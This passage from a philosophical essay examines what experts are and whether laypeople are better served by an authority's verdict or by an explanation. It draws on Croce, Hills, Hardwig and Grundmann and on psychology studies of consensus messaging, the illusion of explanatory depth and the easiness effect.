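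Coady thinks abilities such as curiosity are only evidence of expertise, not part of it, and the case of the injured scholar seems to support him. Croce answers that a talented person might understand a field and still lack the curiosity or perseverance to contribute to it. This is true, but it shows only that she isn't a good researcher, and Coady would say she could still be an expert.

### Do experts have to explain themselves?

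Christian Quast thinks that serving other people is part of what makes someone an expert. According to *Objective Expertise and Functionalist Constraints* (Croce 2019), Quast defines an expert in relation to a client who needs some service. The expert must be competent to provide the service, able to explain it, and willing to do both when appropriate. In one of Quast's examples, a consultant values a wine cellar correctly, but the client has reason to doubt her figure and she can't or won't explain it. Quast concludes that she isn't an expert. But his father-in-law, whose hobby is handicrafts, counts as an expert for Quast and his wife because he can fix their leaking drain pipe.

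Croce objects that many experts can't explain what they do. A civil engineer may know how to demolish a bridge and how to discuss it with other engineers, but not how to explain the risks to the public. Great athletes often make poor coaches. Croce also brings back Ivory Tower, now a man working on cameras that can see through walls. The cameras could help rescue teams find people, but he refuses to discuss them with anyone. Croce thinks Ivory Tower is an expert and is serving laypeople anyway.

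Croce adds that if expertise depended on what particular clients need, there would be far too many kinds of it. His aunt, who helps people in a small Italian village to like and comment on Facebook posts, would be an expert in exactly that. Letting expertise depend so much on the client would also be risky, because laypeople are often bad at judging who is competent.

Quast's wine consultant shows that explanation matters, but perhaps not in the way he intends. If she can't explain her figure, her client has less reason to believe it, but she is no worse at valuing wine. It would be clearer to call her an expert whom her client can't recognise as one.

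Quast (2020) argues in *On How Expertise Ascriptions Work* that whether it is true to call someone an expert depends partly on the standards of whoever is assessing the claim. In a related dispute, Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik hold that nobody has expert authority unless the public regards them as an expert, but Watson (2025) rejects this.

In his answer to Quast, Croce also broadens his definition of an expert. He now counts both practitioners, such as doctors who treat patients, and innovators, such as researchers who develop new treatments, and he calls teachers and science popularisers "novice-oriented experts". The broader definition is more sensible than his earlier one, which would exclude a family doctor who diagnoses brilliantly but has never done research. It also suggests that the dispute over what experts are for was partly about who counts as an expert.

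It still matters that some people are good at research and bad at explaining it, whatever we call them. Croce thinks that in an ideal world researchers would do the teaching, because their students would get up-to-date information and learn which issues to explore. But he thinks researchers who can't teach serve society better by doing research. How often people have one talent without the other is an empirical question. Croce answers it with imagined cases, though he acknowledges that we probably need empirical work to find out exactly which dispositions make someone good at helping novices.

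### Must an authority know the people she serves?

Popowicz rejects Croce's requirement that an authority have a personal relationship with the people she serves, because we can learn from authorities who don't know we exist. You might read a physicist's books on string theory, or hear a mathematician who is thinking aloud dismiss the method you have been using. Popowicz thinks the dismissal could give you an authoritative reason to change your method. He adds that even if authorities need to be sensitive to people's needs, someone who makes educational videos can be sensitive to her audience without a personal relationship with any of them.

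A video-maker who knows where beginners usually get confused can help them understand, as a good textbook author can. She is less sensitive to each viewer's needs than a tutor would be, but Croce already accepts that people have these abilities to different degrees. A mathematician you overhear calling a method useless is a weaker example. If you drop the method because of that remark, you have taken his word without learning what is wrong with the method, so he is at most an authority of belief for you.

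The requirement is also hard to defend because Croce later argues, in the paper on paternalism, that groups and institutions can have novice-oriented abilities. For example, he says that a team of education researchers reforming a region's schools should be sensitive, as a body, to what the youngest pupils need and can follow. Its members will never meet most of those pupils. For institutions, Croce follows the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who thinks an institution can have a virtue only if the people who created its structures and procedures were virtuous. On this view, a health service could be sensitive to patients' needs because the people who designed its leaflets found out what patients tend to misunderstand.

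Popowicz also objects that Croce counts too many people as authorities. Suppose Popowicz emails his dissertation supervisor to ask about the weather in Cologne, and the supervisor replies that it is cold. On Croce's account, the supervisor is now an authority on the weather there. Popowicz would reserve the word for people who know how to take part in the relevant kind of inquiry, as meteorologists do. It seems harmless to call the supervisor an authority on whether it is cold outside his window, as long as we don't expect him to explain why.

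### Can someone explain a field without doing research in it?

If we applied Popowicz's condition strictly, many science teachers and journalists wouldn't be authorities, because they have never done research. Yet some of them explain science very well. The doctor who helped the vaccine student only needed to see that the student had to find out how many people were vaccinated. She didn't need to be able to run a vaccine trial.

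But she would have needed to know something about how researchers test vaccines if the student had asked whether vaccinated people might be healthier to begin with. Someone who had only memorised a good explanation of the percentages couldn't have answered. So a good explainer often has to know how people in the field do their research and what can go wrong, even if she couldn't do the research herself.

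This matters more when people ask how sure researchers are, especially when the research is new. A school teacher can explain how vaccines work from a good textbook. But if a pupil asks about a surprising result that came out last week, the teacher may have no way of knowing that half the researchers in the field already doubt it. She would have to ask one of them or say she doesn't know.

Croce's two lists of abilities overlap somewhat. The teacher who wonders how her pupil got two fifths is showing curiosity, which Croce lists as a research-oriented ability. A researcher also needs some empathy, because she will struggle to persuade her colleagues if she can't imagine what they will find unclear. Croce says only that the lists are largely different, which seems true, since someone can be curious about prime numbers without being curious about how a nine-year-old thinks.

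### Can a group divide the work?

If few people are good at both research and explanation, a group might divide the work among its members. Croce argues in *For a Service Conception of Epistemic Authority* that a group is an expert in a domain if it has research-oriented abilities and more true beliefs about the domain than most people and groups do. He thinks a group can meet these conditions even if its individual members don't. In one of his examples, several engineers each carry out part of a test on a new material for drones and enter their results into a computer, which combines them and predicts that the material is strong enough. Croce says the team then knows this, although no single engineer does.

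Groups can divide up virtues as well. Fricker imagines four soldiers on night watch who each look in a different direction, so that together they are vigilant on all sides. Croce applies the idea to a team of biologists who take a public stand against opponents of vaccination. Some write a statement explaining the value of their research to a wide audience, some discuss how to respond to political attacks, and others seek support from their institution's board. He uses this case to show that a group can have intellectual courage. Writing for a wide audience takes novice-oriented abilities, so the case also suggests that a group can both do research and explain it. One biologist could be as silent as Ivory Tower if another could explain his findings well.

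But the biologists can't work as independently as the soldiers. Each soldier can watch his own side without knowing what the others see, while whoever writes the statement has to know what her colleagues found and how sure they are. She also has to be able to consult them when a reader asks something she can't answer. Lackey's oncologist Matilda, who had only a colleague's diagnosis to pass on, couldn't do this.

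Croce leaves understanding out of his definition of a collective expert because he thinks extending it to groups would be complicated. The drone engineers show one reason. They can tell a customer that the material is strong enough, but if she asks why, each of them can describe only one part of the test. She might be able to put the parts together herself, but then they would have given her information, not an explanation. To explain it to her, at least one of them would have to find out what the others did and see how the results fit together, and it would help if that engineer were the one who spoke to her.

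## What is missing when someone has only the true conclusion?

The engineers' customer can build a good drone knowing only that the material is strong enough. Socrates makes a similar point in Plato's *Meno* (translated by W.R.M. Lamb, 1924). A man who knows the road to Larissa, a town in northern Greece, can lead others there, but a man who has never been there and has only a true opinion about which road to take will guide them just as well. Meno then wonders why anybody prizes knowledge more than true opinion.

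Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose figures ran away unless someone tied them down. True opinions do us good while they stay, but they don't stay long unless we fasten them with what Lamb translates as "causal reasoning". Once fastened, they become knowledge, which is again *epistēmē* in the Greek. Working out the cause of something sounds like coming to understand why it is so.

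Plato is right that a belief with no reasons behind it is easy to lose. If a shepherd tells the second traveller that the other road is quicker, the traveller has only one person's word to set against another's. But it isn't always good for a belief to last. Some people never give up what a guru told them, and a traveller who hears that a flood has destroyed the bridge ought to change his mind. Ideally, he would give up his belief in response to good objections but not bad ones, and for that he needs to know what the belief depends on.

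The traveller who knows the area can also find a way round a flooded bridge, or go on from Larissa to the next town, which is a second advantage that Socrates doesn't mention. The other man's one true opinion doesn't help him do either.

### Six abilities and a grapefruit

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, describes this second advantage more exactly. She has moral questions in mind, but her account also works for others. Suppose that something is true, and that you correctly believe both that it is true and what the reason for it is. To understand why it is true, you must also be able to do six things, at least in the right circumstances:

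1. follow someone else's explanation of why it is true
2. explain why it is true in your own words
3. work out the conclusion from the reason
4. work out a similar conclusion from a similar reason
5. give the right reason when you have only the conclusion
6. give the right reason for a similar conclusion.

Suppose a doctor prescribes simvastatin, a common cholesterol medicine, and tells the patient to avoid grapefruit while taking it. An enzyme in the gut wall normally destroys much of each dose before it reaches the blood. Grapefruit contains substances that disable this enzyme, so more of the medicine gets through, and too much can damage the muscles. The table compares a patient who knows only to avoid grapefruit with one who also understands why.

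| Question | Has only the conclusion | Also understands why |
|---|---|---|
| Can I drink grapefruit juice with my tablet? | No | No |
| Can I take the tablet at night and eat grapefruit at breakfast? | Doesn't know | No, because the gut needs a day or more to replace the enzyme |
| Can I take an antibiotic that blocks the same enzyme? | Doesn't know | Not without asking, because it could have the same effect |
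| What would a herbal remedy do if it made the body produce more of the enzyme? | Doesn't know | It would probably weaken the medicine |
| Can I eat marmalade made from Seville oranges? | Doesn't know | Doesn't know, but can ask whether they contain the same substances (they do) |

On the first question, the two patients are equally safe, like the two travellers to Larissa. Answering the next three questions requires Hills's third and fourth abilities. The first patient might also guess the wrong explanation. If she supposes that grapefruit *weakens* the medicine, she might take an extra tablet after eating some by mistake, even though her belief that she should avoid grapefruit is still true.

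The second patient can also make mistakes. Grapefruit juice reduces the effect of fexofenadine, a hay fever medicine, by interfering with a protein that helps carry the medicine from the gut into the blood. If she reasoned from what she knows about simvastatin, she would expect the opposite. Hills's fourth and sixth abilities concern *similar* cases, and a layperson who understands one case well may not know which others are similar.

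### Why does moral deference seem worse?

Few people would criticise the first patient for taking her doctor's word, but many philosophers think deferring to someone on a moral question is different. In Hills's example, you wonder whether it is permissible to eat meat. If a friend tells you that animals can suffer, you can simply believe her. But it seems odd to believe that eating meat is wrong just because she says so. Hills calls this "pure moral testimony", and asks why accepting it should be odd if it can give you knowledge.

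Hills thinks the problem with deferring to a friend about morality can't be that there is no moral knowledge to pass on, because then you shouldn't make moral judgements at all. Yet people who dislike moral deference think you should make up your own mind.

Another explanation is that moral experts are hard to identify. Bina, Bonicalzi and Croce, in *Epistemic Authorities and Skilled Agents*, observe that we usually recognise experts by their track records, qualifications, reputation and agreement with colleagues. These signs work badly in ethics because people disagree about what counts as getting it right. Even so, they cite a survey of more than 4,000 philosophers in which a large majority believed in moral expertise but disagreed about what a moral expert is. Hills adds that you only need someone with good judgement on the question at hand, not someone who is right about everything. And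 if moral judgements are generally unreliable, yours are too, so that is no reason to prefer them.

Hills argues that someone who defers lacks moral understanding, and that acting well requires it. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give their customers the correct change, one out of duty and the other self-interest. Hills imagines a well-meaning shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because someone told him it was right. He does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right, so she thinks his action lacks moral worth.

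Markovits objects that if your doctor tells you to take a medicine, her advice is a good reason to take it, so you seem to do the right thing for the right reason. Hills answers that in the moral case this view leaves no clear difference between the adviser, who sees why the action is right, and the person who follows her advice.

Howell thinks the problem lies in the person's character. If you believe only on someone's word that you should give to the needy, you may feel no wish to do it, and the belief may be unconnected to your other moral beliefs. Hills replies that the same can happen to people who judge for themselves, and that trusting someone reliable may be a first step towards a better character.

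Paulina Sliwa doubts that there is anything wrong with moral deference as such. She points out that some of the standard examples involve people who don't know that killing the innocent is wrong. Their ignorance is disturbing, but asking someone is a sensible way to correct it. Other examples, such as whether to eat meat, involve disputed questions, and it would be unwise to trust any one person on a disputed question, moral or not. And some people who ask for moral advice are trying to avoid responsibility. Hills agrees that these factors partly explain why moral deference seems odd but thinks it is still an open question whether they explain it fully. Erich Matthew Jones goes much further than Sliwa and argues that we should take seriously the idea that testimony is the only basic source of justification for moral beliefs.

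Even if Hills is right about what deference lacks, it doesn't follow that people should ignore good moral advice. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013), a blog post about Hills's earlier work, objects that relying on testimony may be less than ideal without being bad, and that disregarding it may bring you no closer to understanding. Hills now says something similar. A temperate person stops after one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop after one would do better not to copy her. Likewise, some people should exercise their own moral judgement to improve it, while others should find a good adviser and do as she says.

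Hills discusses Peter, a man Karen Jones described in 1999, who is firmly opposed to sexism but bad at recognising it. When women explain why a subtle case is sexist, he can sometimes see it, which is the first ability on Hills's list. But he can't identify new cases himself, so he lacks the fourth. Jones thinks he should have believed the women even when he couldn't see their reasons, and this seems right. Until his judgement improves, he will treat people better by listening to those who recognise sexism more reliably.

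The patient and the shopkeeper lack much the same thing, but the lack matters more for the shopkeeper. A patient who avoids grapefruit only because her doctor said so protects her muscles just as well as one who knows about the enzyme, and nobody thinks less of her for it. When we judge how someone treats other people, we also care about her reasons. This would explain why moral deference seems worse than medical deference, even when the adviser is reliable.

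### Can anyone do without deference?

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that relying on other people's conclusions is unavoidable and usually rational. He lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He also doubted that he could ever follow some evidence, such as the case for relativity, because he had struggled with first-year calculus.

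Hardwig thinks it is rational to believe something if you have good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons to believe it. You can check on a heart specialist by asking your family doctor, but then you are relying on your family doctor. You can also raise objections, but only someone with the specialist's training can tell whether they are any good. You may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems good to you. Hardwig concludes that rationality "sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". He thinks a patient shouldn't read up on her illness and then diagnose herself.

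Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics experiment on short-lived charmed particles, one of a series that cost perhaps $10 million. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took roughly another 50. The researchers examined more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. The paper had 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it. Nobody could have done all this alone, and one of the authors expected a better technique to overtake the results within three years.

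Hardwig allows two exceptions. A layperson can reasonably refuse to defer if she has reason to think the expert is biased or dishonest. If the best experts disagree, she should suspend judgement or, if she can't, admit that she has no rational basis for choosing.

He also claims that a layperson's reasons for trusting an expert aren't evidence that what the expert says is true. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, accepts that experts depend on one another but rejects this claim. Almassi seems right, since a doctor's warning about grapefruit makes it more likely, from the patient's point of view, that grapefruit is dangerous for her. But she can have strong evidence of this kind without having any idea why grapefruit is dangerous for her.

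Hardwig's argument shows that nobody can understand everything she has good reason to believe, but it leaves open whether understanding some of it is better than having only the conclusions. The physicists presumably understood why charmed particles were worth looking for and what would count as finding one, even if they took many of the numbers on trust. If they had known only a list of results, they would have had little idea what to measure next. Hardwig himself says he can choose where to be independent.

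### Is understanding just more knowledge?

A defender of the belief-transfer account could agree that the first patient lacks something but say that it is only more knowledge. Sliwa and several other philosophers think that understanding why something is so is a kind of knowledge. On this view, an electrician would understand the house fire better than the boy did only because she knows more about wiring. The patient likewise needs to know about the enzyme and how long it takes to recover, which her doctor could tell her in a minute.

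This argument is strong because whenever we say what the patient lacks, we seem to name another fact. Hills replies that you can know why something is so without being able to handle similar cases. The patient might learn to say "because of an enzyme" and have no idea what follows from it. Howell answers that knowing why also requires abilities. If he is right, the two sides mainly disagree about what to call those abilities, and a doctor who says only "avoid grapefruit" hasn't given the patient knowledge of why or understanding.

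In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, Sliwa argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong. She thinks Hills's list is too narrow, partly because it can't explain why first-hand experience matters for moral understanding. For example, a man who remembers his own humiliation at school may see at once that a joke is cruel but be unable to say why. He would be weak in Hills's second and fifth abilities, yet it would be strange to say he understands less than an articulate colleague who has never noticed such cruelty.

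This is a good objection to the list, but it doesn't show that having the true conclusion is enough. Someone who takes a friend's word that one joke was cruel hasn't learned to tell which other jokes are cruel. Sliwa and Hills disagree about what moral understanding is, but both think it takes more than one true belief.

### Do laypeople do worse when they reason for themselves?

Grundmann's case for deference is more practical. In *Facing Epistemic Authorities*, he argues that laypeople who judge experts' claims by their own sense of what is plausible will often reject true ones. One of his examples is the Monty Hall puzzle. You choose one of three doors, one of which has a car behind it. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door that doesn't have the car and offers to let you switch to the third. About 85% of people stay with their first choice, usually because they think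 the chances are now equal. But switching wins two times out of three, because your first choice is wrong that often, and whenever it is, the car is behind the door you can switch to.

A person who believes a mathematician about this will switch, but one who waits for the answer to seem plausible will probably stay. The person who follows the explanation has an advantage over both when the problem changes. If the host didn't know where the car was and happened to open an empty door, the two remaining doors would be equally likely to hide it. Someone who had learned only that switching doubles your chances would get this case wrong.

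Grundmann also has a more general argument. Bryan, who is brilliant at mental arithmetic, tells you that 175,998 plus 22,453 is 198,451. If you work it out yourself and agree with him, your answer makes no difference. If you disagree, you have probably made a mistake. So Grundmann thinks you shouldn't use your own calculation to decide what to believe.

Grundmann also rejects Lackey's recommendation to weigh the expert's view against your own. Suppose an expert thinks a claim is 55% likely, you think it is 10% likely, and you consider her twice as trustworthy as yourself. The weighted average is (2 × 55% + 10%) ÷ 3, or 40%. You would then think the claim is probably false, although the person you trust more thinks it is probably true. Lackey would reply that a sufficiently reliable expert deserves more weight than this, but Grundmann considers it arbitrary to give her whatever weight her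 view needs to prevail.

The calculation shows that weighing and deferring can lead to different beliefs, but it doesn't show that deferring leads to true beliefs more often. Whether it does depends on whether laypeople can tell when they are likely to be right, and Grundmann cites psychological research suggesting that they often can't. *The limits of autonomous critical thinking* (Moldovan, 2025) lists Huemer and Matheson as other philosophers who have criticised assessing technical arguments without relying on experts.

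Grundmann's argument assumes that the authority has very likely already considered the layperson's evidence. This is true of Bryan, who needs only the two numbers, but it is less often true of doctors. Suppose the patient gets a chest infection on holiday, and a doctor who doesn't know she takes simvastatin prescribes clarithromycin, an antibiotic that blocks the enzyme. If she defers perfectly to both doctors, she will take both medicines and may come to harm. If she understands why grapefruit was a problem, she is more likely to wonder whether the antibiotic could be one too, and to mention her tablets. She can do this and still accept the second doctor's answer without question.

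Grundmann could rightly say that nothing in his view stops the first patient from mentioning her tablets. But she has less reason to think of it, because part of what she lacks is a sense of which facts about herself her doctor needs to know.

Grundmann concedes that people who always deferred would never gain understanding, and that experts would eventually die out because nobody would learn to reason about their subjects. His solution is to separate practice from belief. He describes a lay mathematician who believes theorems because an expert tells him they are true, and then tries to prove them as an exercise. When he proves one, he grasps why it is true, and by tracking how often his answers match the expert's, he learns how good he is getting. The patient could do the same by guessing whether Seville marmalade is safe before she asks her pharmacist.

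This is a sensible compromise, and it limits Grundmann's argument against the rival account. He gives laypeople good reason not to overrule experts, but he gives experts no reason to withhold explanations.

### When is the conclusion enough?

A true conclusion is most likely to be enough when you have a single question. A tourist who will visit Larissa once needs only to know which road to take. Even then, her adviser has to be right about that road. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) makes the related point that whether someone has authority on a question depends on how well founded her belief about it is, not only on her general expertise. A heart specialist who has never looked into how grapefruit affects medicines may know less about it than a pharmacist.

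It also helps if the answer is stable. The warning about grapefruit holds for as long as the patient takes simvastatin, so she can learn it once. If her doctor switches her to a medicine that this enzyme doesn't break down, the warning may no longer apply. She could then needlessly avoid grapefruit for years, which would do her little harm, but an out-of-date belief about her dose could be much more serious.

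People need less understanding when they can go back to an adviser with questions. A patient who can ring her pharmacist about every new medicine doesn't need to work out the answers herself. But she has to realise that there is something to ask, and this is hardest for someone who has only the conclusion. Her doctor could add two instructions: tell everyone who treats you that you take simvastatin, and ask before you start any other medicine. These would keep her safe in many of the situations where she would otherwise need to understand the enzyme, which counts in favour of the belief-transfer account.

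A doctor's instructions work only in situations that the doctor foresaw. The conclusion alone is much less likely to be enough when you face new cases by yourself, when your advisers disagree and you have to act anyway, or when you have to justify your decision to someone else. A nurse who teaches patients about their medicines needs to answer their questions, and a juror has to discuss the verdict with the other jurors. In moral matters, it may also matter that you act for the right reasons.

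Even the patient with three instructions could get into difficulty. St John's wort, a herbal remedy that many people take for low mood, makes the body produce more of the enzyme, which can weaken simvastatin. She might buy some in a health food shop, where nobody asks what else she takes, and not realise that a herb counts as a medicine.

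## What happens when laypeople get explanations instead of verdicts?

Experiments can help show whether the patient on simvastatin would be safer with a lesson about enzymes than with her doctor's instructions, since the answer depends partly on how people behave. Psychologists have studied how laypeople respond when they hear a verdict, meaning what experts have concluded, and when they also hear an explanation. Most weren't trying to test Zagzebski's or Jäger's account of authority. Many wanted to know how to get more people to accept climate science, so they measured acceptance, which a person can have without understanding anything about the climate.

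### Telling people that scientists agree

The broadest test of a verdict is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), in which Bojana Večkalov and colleagues recruited 10,527 people online. Participants first estimated the percentage of climate scientists who agree that humans are changing the climate, and their average guess was 85%. One group then read that the true figure is 97%, a second group also read that 88% of experts consider climate change a crisis, and a third read a control message.

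The 97% message raised people's estimates of the consensus by 0.47 standard deviations compared with the control message. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read the 97% message would give the higher estimate about 63 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. Belief that humans cause climate change rose by only 0.10 standard deviations, so the person who had read the 97% message would hold the stronger belief about 53 times in 100. Worry rose by 0.05 standard deviations, and there was weak evidence against any effect on support for public action. Adding the figure about a crisis made no further difference to beliefs, worry or support.

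Participants seem to have learned what the experts think without coming to believe it, but this is weak evidence against the belief-transfer account because the experiment doesn't tell us much about how people respond to a verdict that is new to them. Participants already thought that 85% of climate scientists agreed. Anyone willing to take scientists' word would probably have done so at 85%, and hearing 97% would give her little reason to change her mind. The samples were also younger and better educated than the general public, and many participants probably accepted climate change before they started.

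*The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2015), an earlier American study, tested 1,104 people who knew less about the consensus, estimating it at 67% on average. Various versions of the message, including pie charts and metaphors, raised the average estimate by 12.8 percentage points relative to the control group. In the study's statistical model, each extra point was associated with a rise of 0.15 points, on a scale from 0 to 100, in belief that humans cause climate change. Multiplying the two gives an effect of about 2 points.

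Both studies found that the message worked at least as well on people who might have been expected to resist it. Republicans responded more than Democrats in the American study, and in the international one, people with less trust in climate scientists corrected their estimates more. Večkalov and colleagues think this is because these people started with lower estimates, which could rise further. Still, a one-sentence verdict helped somewhat, didn't backfire, and takes almost no effort to deliver.

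Neither study measured understanding. A participant could raise her estimate from 67% to 97% and worry more about the climate while believing that carbon dioxide warms the Earth by making a hole in the atmosphere.

### Explaining how the climate warms

Michael Ranney and Dav Clark tried explaining to people how global warming works. In outline, sunlight passes through the air and warms the ground, which gives off invisible infrared radiation. Greenhouse gases let most of the sunlight in but absorb much of the infrared, so adding more of them makes it harder for heat to escape.

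In the first five of the seven experiments in *Climate Change Conceptual Change* (2016), Ranney and Clark found that virtually no Americans knew the basic mechanism of global warming. In four of those five, 2 to 45 minutes of instruction improved people's understanding of it, and the improvement lasted. People who learned it, conservatives as well as liberals, also became more likely to accept that climate change is happening.

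These results are encouraging for Jäger and Malfatti. The results suggest that many people who can't explain global warming have never heard an explanation, and that a short one can teach them something. They also suggest that explaining the science to laypeople needn't make them trust it less.

But the sixth experiment makes it hard to attribute the change in attitudes to understanding. Ranney and Clark gave people seven relevant statistics without explaining the mechanism, and acceptance rose again. When they used misleading statistics in the seventh experiment, acceptance fell and people became much less confident in what they knew.

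Acceptance therefore rose or fell depending on which figures people saw, much as a single figure had made the vaccine student doubt the vaccine. Someone who understands a subject should be harder to mislead in this way. A study would tell us more about understanding if it showed misleading figures to people who have learned the mechanism and to people who know only that scientists agree, and compared how much each group changed its mind.

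### Do people know when they understand?

A layperson who has just heard an explanation has to judge whether she has understood it, and people are often bad at this. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in 2002 with everyday objects. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow* (2024), they first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants used it to rate how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

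People rated their understanding of a topic lower after trying to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called their initial overrating the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as capital cities. This is a difficulty for the rival account of authority, because much of what authorities are supposed to help people understand is how things work.

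People may rate their own understanding highly partly because they misread the question. A later paper, *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024), gives the example of someone trying to connect a phone to a speaker who asks "How does this work?" She wants to know which button to press and has no interest in radio waves. If she rates her understanding highly, she may be correctly reporting that she can use the speaker.

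The other complication is that trying to explain one thing also lowers people's ratings of how well they understand unrelated things. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three experiments with 240, 327 and 264 people from the United States and Canada. In the first, participants who tried to explain how a device worked then rated their understanding of it about 0.3 standard deviations lower, going by the reported test statistic. But trying to explain a zip also made people think they knew less about how snow forms. People often give lower ratings the second time anyway, so some participants in the second and third experiments read a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The drop after explaining was larger than repeated rating could account for.

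Failing to explain something seems to make people more modest in general, but it may not show them exactly what they have got wrong. Socrates' questions are supposed to make Euthyphro aware of a particular conflict in his beliefs. Someone who merely feels ignorant after struggling to explain how a zip works hasn't identified a specific mistake, though she may be more ready to learn.

A layperson who tries to explain an issue may also be readier to listen to experts. In *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion* (2020), Meyers and others asked people to explain an economic issue, such as how trade with China affects the American economy, and then told them what either economists or the public thought about it. Those who had tried to explain the issue changed their opinions more when the views came from economists. The same was true of people who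 had instead tried to explain how a helicopter takes off.

Grundmann worries that laypeople who use their own reasons will trust experts less, but this may depend on how they use those reasons. Someone asked to judge whether an expert's claim sounds plausible may well overrate her own judgement, while someone asked to explain how something works is likely to find that she can't. An authority who wants people both to understand and to defer when they should could start by asking them to explain.

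People overestimate their understanding of climate change as well as of gadgets. *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change* reports a survey in which over 70% of participants said they could explain climate change, but only about 41% then picked out both the definition and the explanation that scientists accept, with three options for each. This was a generous test, since recognising a correct explanation in a list is much easier than giving one.

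### Borrowed understanding

People who get only a verdict can also think they understand. In *You Understand, So I Understand*, Jones and Haga (2025) gave 291 Americans short news reports of invented discoveries, such as stalactites that hum without anyone touching them and a desert stone that turns to liquid in water. Each participant read one report saying scientists could fully explain the discovery and another saying they couldn't. Neither report contained an explanation.

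Participants rated their own understanding of a phenomenon higher when scientists understood it than when scientists didn't. The difference accounted for about 12% of the variation in their ratings, which psychologists would usually call a medium-sized effect. Participants also thought they could explain the phenomenon better when scientists understood it. It made no difference whether the report cited a local newspaper or an academic journal.

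Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb had discovered this effect in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), a set of four experiments with similar made-up phenomena. The first had only 69 participants, and Brown University (2016) stresses that the effect was small and that most people didn't feel they fully understood things such as helium rain. In the second experiment, the effect disappeared when participants learned that the scientists were keeping their explanation secret. Sloman and Rabb think people fail to distinguish their own knowledge from knowledge in their community that they could in principle get hold of. Fullerton, Sloman and Chan also found the effect in China (*Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*).

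One of Jones and Haga's results suggests a more ordinary explanation. Participants were more likely to say that they had *received* an explanation when the report said that scientists had one, and this effect was larger than the effect on their sense of understanding. Jones and Haga argue that this rules out a misreading, because people who mistook the description for an explanation would have done so in both cases. But only one of the reports said that scientists had "thoroughly explained" the discovery, and some people may have taken that sentence as a sign that they had just read the explanation. They would then be wrong about what they had read, but might not be confusing their own understanding with the scientists'.

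On either reading, hearing that experts understand something can make people feel that they understand it a little themselves. So people who simply defer don't always seem to keep clearly in mind that they are relying on someone else. This weakens one possible argument for giving laypeople verdicts instead of explanations, which is that explanations leave them with an exaggerated idea of their own understanding.

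In a second study, Jones and Haga gave 396 people testimony from a mock court hearing. When the expert witness claimed to understand the science, participants found her more credible and gave her testimony more weight. Jurors who weigh expert testimony, as Lackey recommends, may weigh it badly if they wrongly think they have followed the science.

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026), an essay that reports no new experiment, suggests that people feel they know whatever they could quickly find with a search engine or by asking an AI. It predicts that illusions of understanding will grow as finding information gets easier. Sloman and Rabb's result with the secret explanations fits the first suggestion, but the prediction has not been confirmed.

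### When the explanation is easy

Research on the "easiness effect" provides the most direct evidence against explaining things to laypeople. People tend to find an easy account of some science more credible than a difficult one, and to be more confident in judging it for themselves.

Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, tested this with animated videos summarising real psychological studies. Half of the videos used the studies' original abstracts, with terms such as "mediation analysis", and the other half used plain-language summaries. The participants were 179 students at German-speaking universities who were not studying psychology. Each student watched four videos of only one type, each about two minutes long.

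| Students' rating, from 1 to 7 | Advantage of the plain version, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| "I find this summary comprehensible" | 0.67 |
| "I find this summary trustworthy" | about 0.55 |
| I can evaluate whether the study is right | about 0.34 |
| I can make a decision without further information | about 0.20, which could be chance |

The last three figures are conversions from the published test statistics. About half of the students had first watched a four-and-a-half-minute video warning them about the easiness effect, but it made no difference to their ratings.

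The students who saw the plain version felt better able to judge the studies, but nobody checked whether they were. They probably were, to some extent, because you can't evaluate a study without knowing what the researchers did, and a student who has just heard about mediation analysis for the first time may not know. To show that the plain version made people overconfident, the researchers would have had to include some bad studies and see who noticed.

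The earlier experiments are better evidence of overconfidence. Lisa Scharrer and others gave laypeople texts arguing for medical claims, and either left the technical terms in or replaced them with familiar words. According to *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (2021), both versions dealt with the same complicated issue, so judging it reliably would have required an expert either way. Yet readers of the easy version agreed more with the claims, were more confident in their own verdict, and felt less need to consult an expert.

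*When science becomes too easy* (Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues, 2017) describes a study in which participants read real articles, some written for experts and some for the general public, and judged a scientific claim that a friend had asked about. According to the British Psychological Society, participants found both kinds of article credible but agreed more with claims that a popular article supported. They weren't completely confident after reading the popular articles, but they were less likely to say they needed an expert. The researchers think that jargon reminds people how complicated a subject is, and that an easy text makes the picture seem fairly complete.

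Easy texts tend to persuade people more than difficult ones, and this effect is hard to remove. Salzmann and colleagues describe an earlier study in which labels warned readers that fact-checkers disputed the text. The labels made readers more sceptical and keener to ask an expert, but the easy texts were still more persuasive. In another study, though, the effect appeared only when the text agreed with what participants already believed, and some researchers have found that people trust a text more when it looks scientific.

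Experts can help people weigh reasons well without using more jargon, but an explanation meant to do this differs from an easy text with the technical terms taken out. A good doctor would give the vaccine student caveats that are as easy to follow as the rest of the conversation, so that she knows how far she can rely on what she has learned.

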